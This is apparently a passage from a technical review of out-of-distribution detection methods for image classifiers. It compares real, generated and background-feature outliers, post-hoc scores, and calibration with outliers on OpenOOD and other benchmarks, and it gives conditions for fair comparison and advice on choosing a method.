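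Methods that need real outliers use TIN-597 in the CIFAR tests. Zhang and colleagues built it from the 800 ImageNet classes that TinyImageNet doesn't use, after removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, these methods use the other 800 ImageNet classes. Tuning uses a separate set of OOD images, whose classes also differ from those in the test data. The protocol also excludes the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because they contain artifacts.

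The table shows AUROC in per cent for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three training runs. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis distance to a class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. OpenGAN trains a GAN on the classifier's features and uses its discriminator to detect outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
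| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| VOS | 87.7 | 90.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| OpenGAN | 53.7 | 54.6 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

VOS performed about the same as the energy score on an ordinary network. The largest difference was 1.5 points, on CIFAR-100 far-OOD data, and the other five were below half a point. Most of the gains that Du and colleagues reported for VOS on CIFAR-10 therefore do not appear here, though they mainly measured FPR95 and used a different network.

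NPOS had a larger effect, but it did not always improve detection. On ImageNet-200, it reached 94.5% on far-OOD data, higher than every post-hoc score, but only 79.4% on near-OOD data, four points below plain confidence. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, it reached 89.8%, below the 90.6% from nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary network.

Outlier exposure was clearly the best of these methods on near-OOD data, particularly for the two CIFAR datasets. On far-OOD data, it did well for CIFAR-10, but LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training and uses no outliers, did slightly better (96.7%). For ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary confidence.

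### Similar sources with different classes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. They point out that TIN-597 is similar to TinyImageNet, which makes up half of the near-OOD test for CIFAR-100. The two sets share no classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs.

This effect could be large. The near-OOD figure of 88.3% is the average of the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. If detection of TinyImageNet were perfect, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be only 76.6%, below ordinary confidence's average of 80.3% over both datasets. The eight-point gain in near-OOD detection might therefore come entirely from one dataset, though the average alone can't confirm this.

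The ImageNet-200 result fits the same explanation. The ID images and the outliers both come from ImageNet, so the classifier can't separate them by differences in cropping or compression. Outlier exposure gained only 1.5 points on near-OOD data. However, ImageNet-200 differs from CIFAR in many other ways, including the size and variety of its images.

Real outliers aren't enough by themselves, either. Two other methods in the benchmark, MCD and UDG, used the same outliers as outlier exposure but scored 77.1% and 78.0% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, both below the score for ordinary confidence.

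On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues tested no method that trains on real outliers, because it is hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test data. They also lacked the computation to test VOS and NPOS, which generate outliers. Post-hoc scores did best on this dataset. ASH reached 78.2% on near-OOD data and 95.7% on far-OOD data, and training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, raised these to 82.2% and 96.1%. AugMix also raised the network's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, so it is a competitor to synthetic outliers that needs little computation.

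OpenOOD v1.5 predates all the diffusion methods, so it doesn't cover them, and later papers that use its protocol don't necessarily cover them either. *AOE* (2026), for example, compares post-hoc scores, regularised training and five methods that use real outliers, but doesn't include VOS, NPOS or outliers from a diffusion model. There still seems to be no independent comparison of diffusion-generated and real outliers under equal conditions.

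### Outliers from the background of training images

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use background parts of the training images as outliers, so they need neither a generator nor extra data. A photograph of a bird usually also contains branches or sky, and an OOD photograph may contain branches without a bird.

A convolutional network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and normally averages them before the last layer. The method starts with a trained network and fine-tunes it as follows:

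1. Pass each region's vector $z_j$ through the last layer separately, which gives class probabilities for that region.
2. Treat the region as background if the probability of the image's correct class is below $\delta$. The researchers set $\delta$ to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the two datasets with 100 classes, so background means any region where the correct class does worse than an even guess.
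3. Add a penalty to the cross-entropy for background vectors longer than $\mu$:

$$L_{LF} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z_j \in S}\max(\|z_j\| - \mu,\, 0)$$

where $S$ is the set of background vectors.

Shortening a feature vector shrinks the logits. If the last layer has no bias and a vector gives logits of (6, 2, 0), halving the vector's length gives (3, 1, 0). The confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.84 and the energy rises from −6.0 to −3.2. Because the vectors come from real images, the penalty also trains the earlier layers, which VOS cannot do with sampled features.

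The table gives average FPR95 in per cent over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet-100. TagFog trains on generated images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, energy | 26.7 | 69.4 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary training, ReAct | 27.8 | 50.6 | 44.1 |
| VOS | 27.0 | 80.5 | 57.9 |
| NPOS | 18.7 | 45.8 | 36.1 |
| TagFog | 11.2 | 45.3 | 33.5 |
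| Background features, energy | 15.8 | 35.2 | 33.4 |
| Background features, ReAct | 15.4 | 34.8 | 31.8 |

Fine-tuning on background features roughly halved FPR95 on CIFAR-100 with the energy score, and it beat TagFog on two of the three datasets. A large gain therefore doesn't require a generator. A generator may still help, since Liao and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 10.7% on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network and mostly the same OOD datasets. On ImageNet-100 they reported 35.4%, slightly worse than the background method, but they used a smaller network.

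Ye and colleagues did not test near-OOD pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are the hardest case because the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. A network trained with background regions as outliers learns to ignore features such as branches, which should help it reject a photograph of a forest but not an unfamiliar bird on a branch. Ye and colleagues found the largest advantage on two sets of scenes. Their CIFAR tests also include the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD leaves out.

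### Using outliers only to fit a calibrator

Outliers can also be used after training, to help fit a correction to the classifier's probabilities, such as a temperature. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight tasks, from everyday photographs to mammograms. The paper studied dataset shift, in which the images change but the classes stay the same, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. Each shifted image still has a correct class, unlike an OOD image.

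The researchers added photographs of textures to the ID images they used for fitting. There were about a tenth as many textures as ID images, and they were unrelated to any of the tasks. For single networks, this gave the best calibration on shifted data, whether or not the ID images resembled the textures. Plain temperature scaling with added textures did at least as well as a more elaborate calibrator designed for shifted data.

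A two-class example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's logits always differ by 4 and it is right on 95% of ID images. The best temperature is 1.36, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If one OOD image with a random label is added for every ten ID images, half of the OOD predictions count as correct and overall accuracy falls to 91%. The best temperature rises to 1.74, which gives a confidence of 0.91, four points too low for ID images. But if a change of scanner lowers accuracy to 88%, the higher temperature reduces overconfidence from seven points to three.

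The experiments showed the same trade-off, as calibration on ID data often got worse. For ensembles of three networks, adding the textures often worsened calibration on both ID and shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against adding them to ensembles and instead recommend temperature-scaling each member on ID data before averaging.

Ordinary temperature scaling does little for OOD detection, raising near-OOD AUROC by 0.1 to 1.1 points in OpenOOD. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on real outliers and then applying temperature scaling improved calibration on a mixture of ID and OOD images. Good calibration on such a mixture requires the network to distinguish the two.

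### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers should choose settings without using the OOD datasets on which they report results. They should also use training outliers that share no classes with the test data, use the same network for every method, and repeat the training with several random seeds. OpenOOD meets these conditions on its three smaller benchmarks, although Zhang and colleagues used each method's published settings where possible. The methods' developers may have chosen some of those settings using the same popular test sets.

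The other comparisons meet only some of the conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't tune on the test data, but their outliers and test images probably shared classes. The oracles in the UQGAN paper were trained on the test datasets, so their results indicate an upper limit rather than what real outliers can normally achieve. Ye and colleagues used the same network for each method, but they reported only one number for each result and showed the effect of different settings only on the test datasets. Karzanov and Detyniecki tuned the diffusion methods for each dataset to make the comparison fair, but they repeated runs only for their own method.

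An image labelled with an OOD class can also contain an ID object, so keeping the class lists separate doesn't guarantee clean test data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares popular OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers with hand-checked samples of 400 images from each. After the checkers removed every image that contained an ID object, only 235 of the 400 remained from one set of 50,000 images. The highest AUROC of any detector was 83.3% on that full set and 91.3% on the cleaned sample. In a set of plant photographs, 383 images remained and the highest AUROC stayed at 99.8%.

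Methods that use a pretrained model need a further condition, because any gain may come from what that model learned from outside data. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem for detectors that use a diffusion model directly instead of generating outliers with it. They give every detector models from the same family, match the amount of noise added to the images, and count how many times each detector runs the model. A comparison of outlier generators could fix the diffusion model, the number of generated images and the detection score.

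### Choosing between the options

If no suitable outlier data exists, a post-hoc score with data augmentation is the least demanding method to try first, and using background features requires only some additional fine-tuning. Generated outliers make most sense when an ordinary model cannot detect outliers at all, as with street-scene detectors that overlook unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues added this ability by training on painted objects alone, and performance on known objects fell by at most about two percentage points.

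If suitable outlier data exists, outlier exposure has the best evidence for near-OOD detection. In OpenOOD, it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. It can also start from an existing classifier. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 evaluation on plant diseases, fine-tuned its classifier this way but had to start again from ImageNet weights to add a reject class, because the new output disrupted the features the classifier had learned. The main risk of outlier exposure is using too narrow a range of outliers. For example, a plant-disease classifier trained to reject photographs of cars may still accept a leaf from an unfamiliar species.

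If the classifier cannot be retrained, a post-hoc score can be used instead, and the best one depends on the network. ASH and ReAct were the two best on a ResNet-50 in OpenOOD but did much worse on transformers, where relative Mahalanobis distance worked better. Nearest-neighbour distance requires storing features of the training images, which takes memory and could expose private data. Another option is to use a separate diffusion model. Rouzoumka and colleagues detect OOD images from the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model after a single forward pass, without generating images or changing the classifier.
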